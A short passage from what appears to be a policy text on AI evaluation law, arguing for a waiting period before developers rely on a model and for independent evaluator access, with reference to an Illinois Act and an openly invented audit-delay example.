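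A waiting period would give evaluators time to finish their work before the developer relies on the model, which the Illinois Act does not do. In the invented example, the audit report arrived more than four months after the engineers had started using their model. With a legal right to work inside the company, evaluators would also no longer have to please the developer to be let in, provided that the developer could not choose them or have them replaced.
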